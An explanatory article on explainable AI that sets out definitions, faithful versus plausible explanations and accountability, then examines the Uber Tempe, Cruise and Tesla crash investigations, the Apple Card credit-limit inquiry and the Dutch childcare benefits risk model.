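# Explaining AI decisions as a condition of safe use in transport, finance and public life

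## What does it mean for an AI system to explain a decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The concern is nearly as old as practical AI. As Martens, Shmueli and colleagues recount in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), the 1970s medical program MYCIN already had a component for explaining its advice, while the label XAI came much later, from a project of the US military research agency DARPA. Interest revived when banks, carmakers and public agencies began to rely on models whose behaviour was learned from data rather than written by programmers.

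The field still has no agreed definition of an explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares several recent definitions, which differ on how much an explanation has to achieve. One requires it to make any representative member of its audience understand the matter, while another requires only that it contribute to their understanding. Leue and colleagues chose the weaker requirement and defined an explanation as information that contributes to a particular audience's understanding of a particular matter, in a given context and for a given goal. This definition is loose, but it is useful because it makes clear that a request to explain a decision is incomplete until someone has said who wants to know and for what purpose.

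### A rule people can read and a network they cannot

A bank might score loan applications with a rule short enough to print on a card, using income and debt in thousands of euros.

points = 20 + income − debt − 10 × missed payments

The bank takes off a further 10 points if the applicant has a missed payment and also owes more than 10. An application needs 50 points to be approved. Someone with an income of 40, a debt of 15 and one missed payment gets 20 + 40 − 15 − 10 − 10 = 25 points, so the bank refuses the loan.

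Anyone with a pencil can repeat that sum. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, produces something quite different. A deep network also starts from numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or the fields of an application form, and passes them through many layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and puts the total through a simple function, often one that replaces anything negative with zero:

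output of a unit = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a probability of default or a steering angle. A large network has billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's answers with the right answers on many examples, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

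The engineers who own such a network have all of these numbers and can list the output of every unit during any decision. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, accept that a printout of all weights and outputs comes straight from the real decision process, but set it aside because, except on trivial problems, it is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. The printout is in one sense complete, but it isn't expressed in the terms people use to give reasons. In the loan rule, the number 10 is how much a missed payment counts against the applicant. A single weight deep inside a network usually has no such meaning on its own and matters only in combination with thousands of others.

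Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), called an algorithm opaque when people who receive its output have little concrete sense of how the inputs led to it. She identified three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where an owner hides the workings to protect a business or to stop people gaming the system. The second is lack of expertise, because most people cannot read code and formulas. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning, which can prevent even an expert with full access from understanding the system.

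The loan rule could suffer from secrecy. A bank that refused to publish it would leave applicants in the dark about a sum that a schoolchild could do. It could suffer from lack of expertise too, if the bank published it only as program code. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and a patient adviser deals with lack of expertise, but neither does much about scale. It is worth asking which of these a company means when it pleads that its system is too complicated to explain, since sometimes the real obstacle is a trade secret. The term "black box" properly belongs to the case of scale: people can see what goes in and what comes out, but those responsible for the system cannot follow the route between. (In aviation, confusingly, the black box is the flight recorder, whose whole purpose is to let people follow the route.)

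### Four answers to one refusal

If the refused applicant writes to ask why, the bank could honestly give any one of four answers and withhold the other three.

The applicant may want to know what caused the output. The rule started at 20 points, added 40 for income, and subtracted 15 for debt, 10 for the missed payment and 10 for having both. The total was 25, below the threshold of 50. Dividing responsibility among those items (a feature attribution) and finding what would have had to differ for the bank to approve the loan (a counterfactual explanation) are further steps that need their own methods. Even the cause of the output is easy to misread. Martens and colleagues point out that asking why the system denied someone credit is different from asking why that person is not creditworthy. The rule subtracts points for a missed payment, and it may predict well without anybody knowing whether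 missing payments leads people to default or merely accompanies the illness and job losses that do.

The bank may instead offer a justification. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. The bank might reply that past customers with fewer than 50 points defaulted so often that lending to them lost money. If true, this defends the threshold, but it doesn't tell the applicant that a missed payment counted against them. The arithmetic does show exactly how the decision was made, but it gives no reason to think that 10 points is a fair deduction for a missed payment.

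A general description of the system is another kind of information, and it is the same for every applicant. It covers the formula and the threshold, where they came from, how accurate they are, and which applicants the bank should not use them for. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025), a checklist for specifying what explanations a system should offer, divides such information into how the system works and how well it works. With the loan rule, applicants can put in their own figures and find the cause of their refusal. They can't do this with a deep network. The description "a neural network trained on ten years of repayment records" may be accurate, but nobody can work out from it why a particular applicant was refused.

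Finally, there is the log of what happened: which figures the system read and when, which version of the rule was running, what score came out, and whether an employee looked at it before the letter went out. Someone reading the log might discover that the missed payment belonged to another customer with the same name, which they could not learn by studying the formula or the repayment statistics.

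Researchers call an account of one decision a local explanation and an account of the whole model a global one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people need global explanations for scientific understanding or for detecting bias, and local ones when someone wants a specific decision justified. Inferring a global explanation from a local one is risky, even with a rule this small. For an applicant with no missed payments, another €1,000 of debt lowers the score by 1 point. For an applicant with one missed payment who owes exactly €10,000, it lowers the score by 11, because it also triggers the combined penalty. A correct explanation of one refusal can therefore mislead another applicant who hears it. For this reason, Winikoff and colleagues suggest that an explanation should indicate its scope, the range of cases over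 which the same reason would hold.

### Why this and not that

Miller's paper has considerably influenced what researchers think a satisfying explanation looks like. Miller thought most people building explainable systems were relying on their own intuitions about this, and surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other.

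The main finding is that people ask contrastive questions. They ask why something happened instead of something else they had expected, though they often leave the alternative unsaid. Miller calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

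The answer to "Why did you refuse me?" also depends on the comparison the applicant has in mind. If they are thinking of a neighbour who got a loan with the same debt and the same missed payment but an income of 70, which makes 55 points, the answer is income. If they are thinking of last year, when they owed 10, had missed no payments and were approved with exactly 50 points, the answer is the missed payment and the new debt, but not income, which has not changed.

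Contrast makes the explainer's job easier too. In Miller's example, someone who asks why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider needs to hear only that the animal has six legs, whereas a full explanation of the label would also have to cover eyes, wings and sting. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller notes that this advantage disappears if the foil is merely that the fact did not happen, because the questioner is then asking for all the causes. A yes-or-no decision invites that foil, "refused rather than not refused". *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that comparing two outcomes is generally different from asking what change of input would flip the result, but that the difference blurs when only two outcomes exist. A bank that wants to give a short and useful reason therefore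 has to find out what the applicant is comparing the refusal with, which a standard letter cannot do.

Not everyone accepts that all why-questions involve a contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some people want to know how a plain fact came about and need an unbroken chain of causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a different doubt from the philosopher Ruben, who thinks traditional theories of explanation can handle contrast, so the new emphasis on it is interesting but unnecessary. Ruben's point matters little to a bank writing letters, but Van Bouwel and Weber's matters more because a crash investigator would want the whole chain.

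Miller draws three other lessons from the same literature. People pick one or two causes from a very large number and treat those as the explanation. They find statistics unsatisfying without an underlying cause, so a bank is unlikely to satisfy a refused borrower by saying only that people with low scores tend to default. And presenting a chain of causes is not enough to explain something, since a lay reader may be unable to use it. Most of this evidence is about people explaining everyday events to each other. It is good evidence of what listeners expect, but weaker evidence that a refused borrower would benefit from getting an explanation of that kind.

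Selecting causes also creates a risk, because someone who picks two causes out of twenty can pick the two that people will most readily accept. Miller notes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may sometimes work better than the true one.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If that explanation is persuasive but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

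In the loan case, a letter attributing the refusal to a short time in the current job would be plausible, because lenders do consider job tenure, but it would be false, because the rule has no such input. Martens and colleagues give almost the same example, along with a subtler one. In the subtler example, the explanation lists the changes in income, job tenure and loan size that would have secured approval, but the lender does not disclose that changing the applicant's recorded gender alone would have been enough. Every statement in that explanation is true of the model, so an auditor who checked only for false statements would pass it.

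The false letter is easy to catch here because anyone can read the rule. With a black box, the reader has nothing to check the explanation against. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. The tool highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

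Winikoff and colleagues see two ways to get explanations that people can rely on. Engineers can generate them directly from the component that made the decision, or from a log of what it did. Alternatively, they can build a separate model to produce the explanations, but then they have to test whether the explanations match the system's behaviour, for example by changing the supposed reason in a hypothetical case and checking whether the behaviour changes. A post-hoc explanation is one produced by a separate method after the decision, without making the model itself readable.

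Perfect faithfulness is probably unrealistic, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and so will not match the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Six years later, researchers have not settled how to measure that. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to another.

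Some uses may not need a faithful explanation. Sheh and Monteath think that a household robot may reasonably give whichever account of its behaviour the owner will most easily accept, so long as it fits what the owner is likely to see. For forensic work and legal compliance, they insist on the true reason. This division seems sensible, but it would work better if the people choosing the kind of account never had a stake in the answer, and if listeners could tell which kind they were getting. Sheh and Monteath concede that an end user may be unable to tell.

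### What makes a model interpretable

The most direct way to check a reason is to read the model, and this brings in another contested word. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or to present something in understandable terms to a human. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that researchers were using the term for several different things. (This is Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, and no longer the philosopher.) Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, and finds three versions of transparency:

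- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The loan rule is simulatable and decomposable. If the bank extended it to 600 terms, each term might still make sense, but no one could hold the whole rule in mind. Lipton therefore denies that linear formulas and decision trees are inherently interpretable, and thinks a large enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even in a decomposable model, a reader who takes each weight at face value can be misled. A model of flu risk, for example, may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether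 it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. An interpretable model is one simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Whether a model qualifies depends on its size and inputs as well as its type.

Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanation to what they call incompleteness, meaning that designers cannot write down everything they want from a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or fully define a fair lender in a formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty, such as doubt about the position of a missile, which engineers can measure and reason about. On this view, explanation substitutes for tests that nobody knows how to write. They say people can do without explanations when errors have no serious consequences, or when engineers have studied and validated a problem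 so thoroughly in real use that people trust the results. They give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. Since collision avoidance is an exception even though its errors can be deadly, high stakes do not by themselves create a need for explanation on their account.

### Who answers, and to whom

A bank could give a faithful, contrastive and readable reason for every refusal and still not be accountable to anyone. Writing about European Union institutions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal penalties. Bovens counts ombudsmen as forums even though many cannot impose penalties, because they can be very effective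 in securing redress. Bovens also holds that transparency alone is not enough, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular body will examine it.

The definition applies fairly easily to lending. The actor is the bank as deployer, the organisation that uses the system, whether or not another firm built it. The forum might be a court, an ombudsman or a financial supervisor. The scoring model cannot be the actor, since no one can question it under oath or fine it. Bovens's definition also requires two of the four answers, an explanation of the conduct and a justification of it. If the bank can report only that the system returned 25 points, the forum has very little to question.

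The people who put questions to the bank need different things from it, whatever the law in a given country entitles them to.

| Who asks | A typical question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person (the applicant) | Why did you refuse me when you lent to my neighbour? | A short, true reason for this decision, clear enough to correct or contest |
| Operator (the loan officer using the score) | Should I go along with this score? | The main factors in this case and the known weak spots of the system, at a glance |
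| Investigator | What exactly happened to this application? | The record, with a faithful and complete account of the cause |
| Regulator | Does the bank treat some groups worse than others? | A general description, test results and the justification for the design |
| Developer | Why does the model misjudge these cases? | Technical detail, including how the training data led to the errors |

Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and others in which people moved between these roles and took up viewpoints other than their own. Different roles' needs can also conflict. Martens and colleagues note that telling an applicant which income would have been enough reveals the bank's threshold, and that detail a developer finds useful may overwhelm a customer. More disclosure does not always help the weaker party. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) points out that even a lawyer for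 someone harmed by an AI system may be unable to audit the system or make sense of the raw audit data.

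## Why are unexplained decisions a problem in transport?

After a crash, the police can ask a human driver what they saw and why they did not brake. The driver may lie or be mistaken, but investigators can check the answer against skid marks and witness accounts. When software was driving, investigators have to get the same information from stored data, and how much they can get depends on how engineers built the system.

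Anyone investigating a self-driving car crash needs to know what the sensors detected, what the system inferred from it (for instance, that a shape was a cyclist who would keep to the next lane), and which action it chose as a result. They also need to know who could have prevented the crash by braking, supervising the car properly or designing it differently. Two crashes might look identical to a bystander even though one car failed to detect a pedestrian and needs better sensors, while the other detected the pedestrian but wrongly predicted that they would stop.

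### Modular and end-to-end driving

A modular driving system splits the work into stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning picks a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering and braking. Each stage passes its results to the next in a format that engineers defined, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, walking left". If the car stores these results, an investigator can use them to find the stage where the error occurred.

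The chain still has gaps, because perception and often prediction are deep networks. The stored data show which label a network produced but not why, and a printout of its weights would help no more than it did with the loan applicant. But engineers wrote the rules around the networks by hand, for example to limit how hard the car may brake, and anyone with access can read them.

An end-to-end driving model is a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving actions, with no hand-written steps in between. Tesla switched the city driving of its Full Self-Driving software to this design in 2024, and the London company Wayve builds its systems the same way. The design appeals to developers because the network learns whatever distinctions help it to drive, so nobody has to decide in advance which categories of object matter. In other designs, however, an investigator can use those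 categories to trace how sensor data led to an action. Without them, the investigator has only the sensor data and the resulting steering and braking.

Engineers can try to fill the gap by training the network to produce extra outputs, such as boxes drawn around the objects it has detected. A box around a pedestrian shows that the network had information about the pedestrian, but not that the steering depended on it, so the box may be a plausible explanation but not a faithful one. The same doubt applies to the written or spoken explanations that some driving models generate. A better test is to replay the stored sensor data through the same software with the pedestrian edited out and see whether the braking changes. This requires the exact version of the model, which the manufacturer holds.

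It is also possible to study responsibility from behaviour alone. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, starts from a mathematical model of the situation, which lists the possible states of the scene and the odds of moving between them after each action. From this one can calculate the highest and lowest probability of a collision that any way of driving could have produced. The gap between them, called agency, measures how much the car's choices mattered. A second number, the intention quotient, places the car's actual behaviour within the gap:

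intention quotient = (actual probability − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose the worst driving would have made a collision 90% likely, the best 10%, and the car's own driving 20%. Agency is then 0.8 and the quotient is 0.125, so the car behaved much more like a driver avoiding the collision than like one seeking it. The method also examines variations of the scene, because a single crash provides little evidence. It directly addresses whether the car could have prevented the harm, and it would work on an end-to-end model. But its accuracy depends on the model of how cars and pedestrians move, and it doesn't identify what an engineer should repair.

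### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained comprehensive data from Uber and checked it against data from Volvo's own control units where the two overlapped. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the system classified the pedestrian in the last seconds before the crash.

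| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
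| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had therefore picked up the pedestrian in good time. The failure came from a rule that made the system ignore the object's earlier positions when predicting its path each time its label changed. The system treated an unknown object as stationary, and it could assume that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Although the pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, the system did not predict a path that would meet the car's until the last second and a half.

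With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected an emergency, which triggered another rule, a one-second pause before any emergency braking, called action suppression. Uber's engineers had programmed the pause because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently.

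The car never braked hard because it could not stop in time within Uber's limits, and Uber's design did not allow hard braking merely to make a collision less severe. The car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared. Stopping at that rate takes 19.3² / (2 × 7), or about 27 metres, and the car had roughly 22 metres left when the pause began. It was doing 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

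The data were just as useful for checking what the operator said. The operator told investigators that they had been attending to the driving system's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interaction at that point, and the inward-facing camera showed the operator looking down for about five of the last six seconds. A streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on the operator's account throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

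Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the collision, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its braking avoided a collision in 17. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours Volvo.

The NTSB did not establish why the network switched between labelling the same person a vehicle and a bicycle. It attributed the absence of the label "pedestrian" to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but this does not explain the switching among the other labels. Engineers could still repair the rules without understanding the network, which made this gap less important. Uber made the system keep an object's history when the label changed, allowed for people crossing mid-road, and removed the pause. When it simulated the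 crash with newer software, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. However, Uber ran that simulation itself. The new software also differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show which change would have saved the pedestrian.

Had an end-to-end model been driving, investigators would have had no such table to start from, and no rule about discarded history to find.

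The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The agency named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, as well as the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's light oversight. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Only the operator was convicted, although much of the NTSB's report, one of the fullest explanations of an automated driving failure ever published, concerns Uber's design choices.

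### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into what the company had told regulators.

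Exponent traced the second movement to a mistake about where the impact had occurred. The car's software located collisions using the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The pedestrian was lying too close to the car for the lidar to detect anything except a raised leg, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision like this one. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not register the spot as a place to stop, and the car moved off less than a tenth of a second after halting. It stopped again only because the trapped pedestrian made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

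Exponent ruled out a more obvious explanation for the car's second movement, that it no longer classified the pedestrian as a person. The pedestrian's label did come and go after the first collision. But Exponent could rule this out as the cause only because investigators could read the car's rules for what to do after a collision, which treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person.

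The learned part of Cruise's system, a deep network that predicted how people and vehicles would move, is harder to explain. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the timelines in the two reports and found that the car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds in which the pedestrian was first crossing its lane. The network had predicted that the pedestrian would be gone by the time the car arrived, which was correct until the other car became involved. A little later, the predicted paths of the pedestrian and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way. The published technical report has many passages blacked out and does not explain why the network's confidence in its prediction was high enough to justify accelerating towards someone on a crosswalk.

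Koopman and Exponent also differ over how to judge the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided it completely only by braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, at about the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane. The car sent the brake command about half a second later. Exponent thought the collision may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian as well. Koopman objects that the report keeps changing its standard, comparing the car with a human where humans are slow and with an immature robot where a human would have known better. Exponent did concede that an alert human would not have driven on after the impact. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what people should expect from a machine.

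Cruise learned about the dragging much sooner than its regulators did. Its remote assistance contractors connected to the car within seconds, and an engineer posted the news on an internal channel at 3:45 the next morning. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise released, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. Staff planned to play a 45-second video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The city's police, fire and transport departments saw the whole video and discussed it. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received a copy of the video within hours, but Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it had to file with the agency after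 one day and after ten days.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and complained that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators or hide the details from them. The firm had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports put the company in the best possible light, and Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included GM, whose internal discussions do not appear in the firm's report.

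The penalties mostly followed from what Cruise had said, or failed to say. Its chief executive resigned and it dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It then laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise did recall 950 vehicles over the driving fault. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis the following month. In Bovens' terms for accountability, the regulators were a forum that had a video but no one explaining it. A video of a car moving forward doesn't show that the software mistook a frontal impact for a side one, and viewers who haven't been told what to look for may miss even the movement.

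### Key Largo, 2019

*Benavides v. Tesla* depended partly on whether the plaintiffs could get the data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was still responsible for watching the road. He bent down to look for a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

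The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that, within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the package. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who found traces of it on a copy of the car's computer, and Tesla located the package on its own servers. Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden anything.

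With the data as well as the wreckage for evidence, the plaintiffs could argue that the car's cameras had registered the SUV and a person beside it, and that the system had neither braked nor warned McGee. Tesla replied that McGee had a foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed, and that no car of that period would have prevented the crash. The data could help to settle what the cameras had registered, but the jurors had to judge for themselves whether a warning would have made McGee look up in time and whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot on that road.

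In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and attributed the rest to McGee, who had settled with the families separately. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the award as $19.5 million in compensation to the Benavides estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused Tesla's request to throw out the verdict.

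Tesla's appeal to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber has asked the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that product liability law should not require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The court may therefore overturn the verdict or reduce the damages for reasons unrelated to the data.

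### What the rules ask for

Vehicle regulation mostly requires records. The oldest kind comes from the event data recorder, which stores speed, braking, steering and similar measurements from the seconds around a crash. The European Union has required one in every new car since July 2024. The United States does not require them, but regulates what they must capture if fitted. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending the recording period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20, with compliance due to start in September 2027. These recorders were designed for human drivers, and they capture what the car did but nothing about what a driving system had inferred.

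A newer device, the data storage system for automated driving, logs whether the driver or the automated system was in control. A UN regulation in force since 2021 requires it in cars with automated lane keeping, which steer themselves within a motorway lane. The device makes a time-stamped entry whenever the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The log is valuable when a driver and a manufacturer each say the other was driving. In Tempe, such a log would have shown that Uber's system was on and that the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, but it would not have contained any of the nine rows in the NTSB's table.

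Some rules go further and require a justification in advance. After Tempe, the NTSB urged NHTSA to make companies submit a safety self-assessment before testing automated cars on public roads, and NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the recommendation. The UN has since drafted a regulation covering automated driving systems in general, which its vehicle standards forum planned to vote on in June 2026. UN vehicle regulations take effect only after at least six months' notice, so this one could not bind manufacturers before about January 2027. The draft requires manufacturers to store data, report on how their systems perform in use, and provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. A safety case gives reasons for trusting the whole system, much as the bank might defend its threshold with repayment statistics, but it is not meant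 to explain a single decision, such as why a particular car moved off with someone underneath it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on accountability. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The government can make collecting and sharing data a condition of authorisation. Companies commit an offence if they give false safety information or withhold required information; Cruise was penalised for similar conduct. The Act also creates inspectors who, like the NTSB, investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations, and the government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

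An inspector with these powers could press a company for its reasons, and might get them if the system is modular. With an end-to-end model, the company may have little to hand over except data, and the Act doesn't require it to use a design that investigators can follow. None of these rules gives an injured person the right to be told why the car acted as it did. The EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but exempts safety systems used to manage road traffic.

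## Why are unexplained decisions a problem in credit, benefits and markets?

Police investigate fatal crashes, often alongside a safety agency that can demand data, but usually nobody investigates when a bank sets a credit limit too low or an agency wrongly stops a benefit. The affected person has to notice the mistake, guess its cause and persuade someone to review the decision, all of which is harder without a reason. In markets, the people who lose out may never notice, because a shopper who pays 10% too much has no way to tell.

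### Two spouses, two credit limits

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. The bank decided who got one and how much they could borrow. On 7 November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. A customer service agent had been unable to explain the difference. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's. PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* recounts that he also said it was hard to reach a human for a correction.

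The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. The department looked for disparate treatment (deliberate use of sex or another protected characteristic) and disparate impact (unequal outcomes from a neutral-looking policy). It ran a regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other respects, on data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that men and women with equivalent credit records had similar outcomes. The spouses who complained typically had different credit scores from their partners, sometimes because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

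The department acknowledged that the regression could not detect unfair causes of the differences in credit records. Lenders may lawfully consider income, assets and credit history, but all of these partly reflect past discrimination.

The entrepreneur had suspected a black box, apparently wrongly. When the department asked about the people who had complained to it, the bank identified the factors behind each decision, such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. The department found that the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy. This is reassuring, but it tests plausibility more than faithfulness, since the report describes no check that those factors had produced the limits.

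So the bank could explain its decisions to its regulator, but it had not explained them to its customers. US law required it to give reasons only when it refused credit, not when it set a low limit. Cardholders also had to wait six months before they could appeal against their limit. The department thought that the bank, under pressure to meet a launch date, had not prepared for its decisions to surprise people. Within days of the complaints, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. The couples still got no public account of whether the original limits had been mistakes or the bank was reacting to bad publicity.

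The bank and Apple later published a description of the data behind credit decisions, and in June 2020 they started a programme, Path to Apple Card. It gives some refused applicants a list of steps, such as paying down debt, and guarantees approval to those who complete them. The list is in effect a counterfactual explanation. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them.

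### A risk score without reasons

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, even the officials who used the scoring system could not see why it gave the scores it did. The Netherlands covers part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for people on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so parents may have to return some of the money. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began scoring applications with what they called a risk classification model.

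Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which relies heavily on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, describes how the model selected families. The model's developers compared correct past applications with incorrect ones and derived several dozen risk factors, each worth a number of points. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher its total. The model was also self-learning, so it could change with experience without a programmer rewriting it. The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a caseworker.

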